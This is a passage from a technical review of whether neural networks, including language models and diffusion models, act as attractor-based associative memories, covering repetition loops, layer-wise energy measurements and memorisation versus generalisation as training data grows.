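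The evidence for attractors is better in the text that models generate. Each token a model generates becomes part of its next input, so the whole network runs in a loop. GPT-2 and Pythia can get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid found that their chance of escaping depends on the sampling temperature in the same way as a particle's chance of leaving an energy well. The depth of the well is the difference in score between the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) similarly describes true and false answers as two basins, with the false one harder to leave. But both results concern changes from one generated token to the next, so they do not show that a single pass through the layers approaches an attractor.

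### Energy from layer to layer

The most direct test would be to compute an energy from each layer's weights and compare its value before and after the layer for many inputs. No one seems to have published this measurement for a standard pretrained transformer or Mixer. Farid's review sorts about 200 papers by which ideas from dynamics they test. For the idea that attention lowers an energy as activations pass through the layers, it cites only a proof, which covers attention with a modified softmax. Yang and colleagues, Hoover and colleagues, and Dehmamy and colleagues reported falling energies, but all in networks designed to have an energy.

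Such a measurement could start from the energies in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*. For an MLP, one could use the incoming weights alone to define an energy that is low when the matches are strong, then check whether the MLP's actual output, computed with output weights that aren't tied to the incoming ones, lowers it. Gerstner and Schütze's measurements suggest that most neurons, acting alone, would lower such an energy in the early and middle layers and raise it in the late ones. The total could differ because neurons also change one another's matches.

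The layers of a stack may have different energy functions, so the measurement would also have to include the change in energy from switching from one layer's function to the next.

### Overloaded memories

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, are the trained networks that most closely match an overloaded Hopfield network. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained such models on growing numbers of images and sorted their outputs into three types. Memorised outputs nearly copy a training image. Spurious outputs resemble no training image, but the model repeatedly generates close variants of them. Generalised outputs are not close to any training image or to other outputs.

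Models trained on few images mostly reproduced them. As the training set grew, memorised outputs became rarer, and spurious ones appeared, peaked and disappeared while generalised ones took over. Pham found this sequence on four image datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of churches. Wider networks needed more training images to reach the transition, as expected if larger networks have larger capacity.

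In a small example with training points on a circle, the model learned a separate energy well for each point when there were two. With nine, it also had minima where there were no training points. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. In the image models, the basins of memorised images shrank as the training set grew, until they were about as large as those of the spurious outputs.

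These false memories are stable states, so they are evidence for attractors rather than a key–value table. The results differ from the classical theory beyond the point of overload, where a Hopfield network stops being useful but a diffusion model begins to generate new images. A diffusion model also applies one network many times, as an associative memory does, so the finding does not necessarily apply to a single pass through a stack of different layers.

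Comparable evidence for Mixers or ordinary language models appears to be missing. Jia and colleagues report a 2024 study by Lu and others in which the number of facts a language model can memorise grew linearly with its size. This result is consistent with either kind of memory. Wrong answers that mix several facts would be too, because the values in an overloaded table also interfere with each other. A test for attractors would have to overload a network and check whether its wrong answers are states that stay unchanged when a layer is applied repeatedly.
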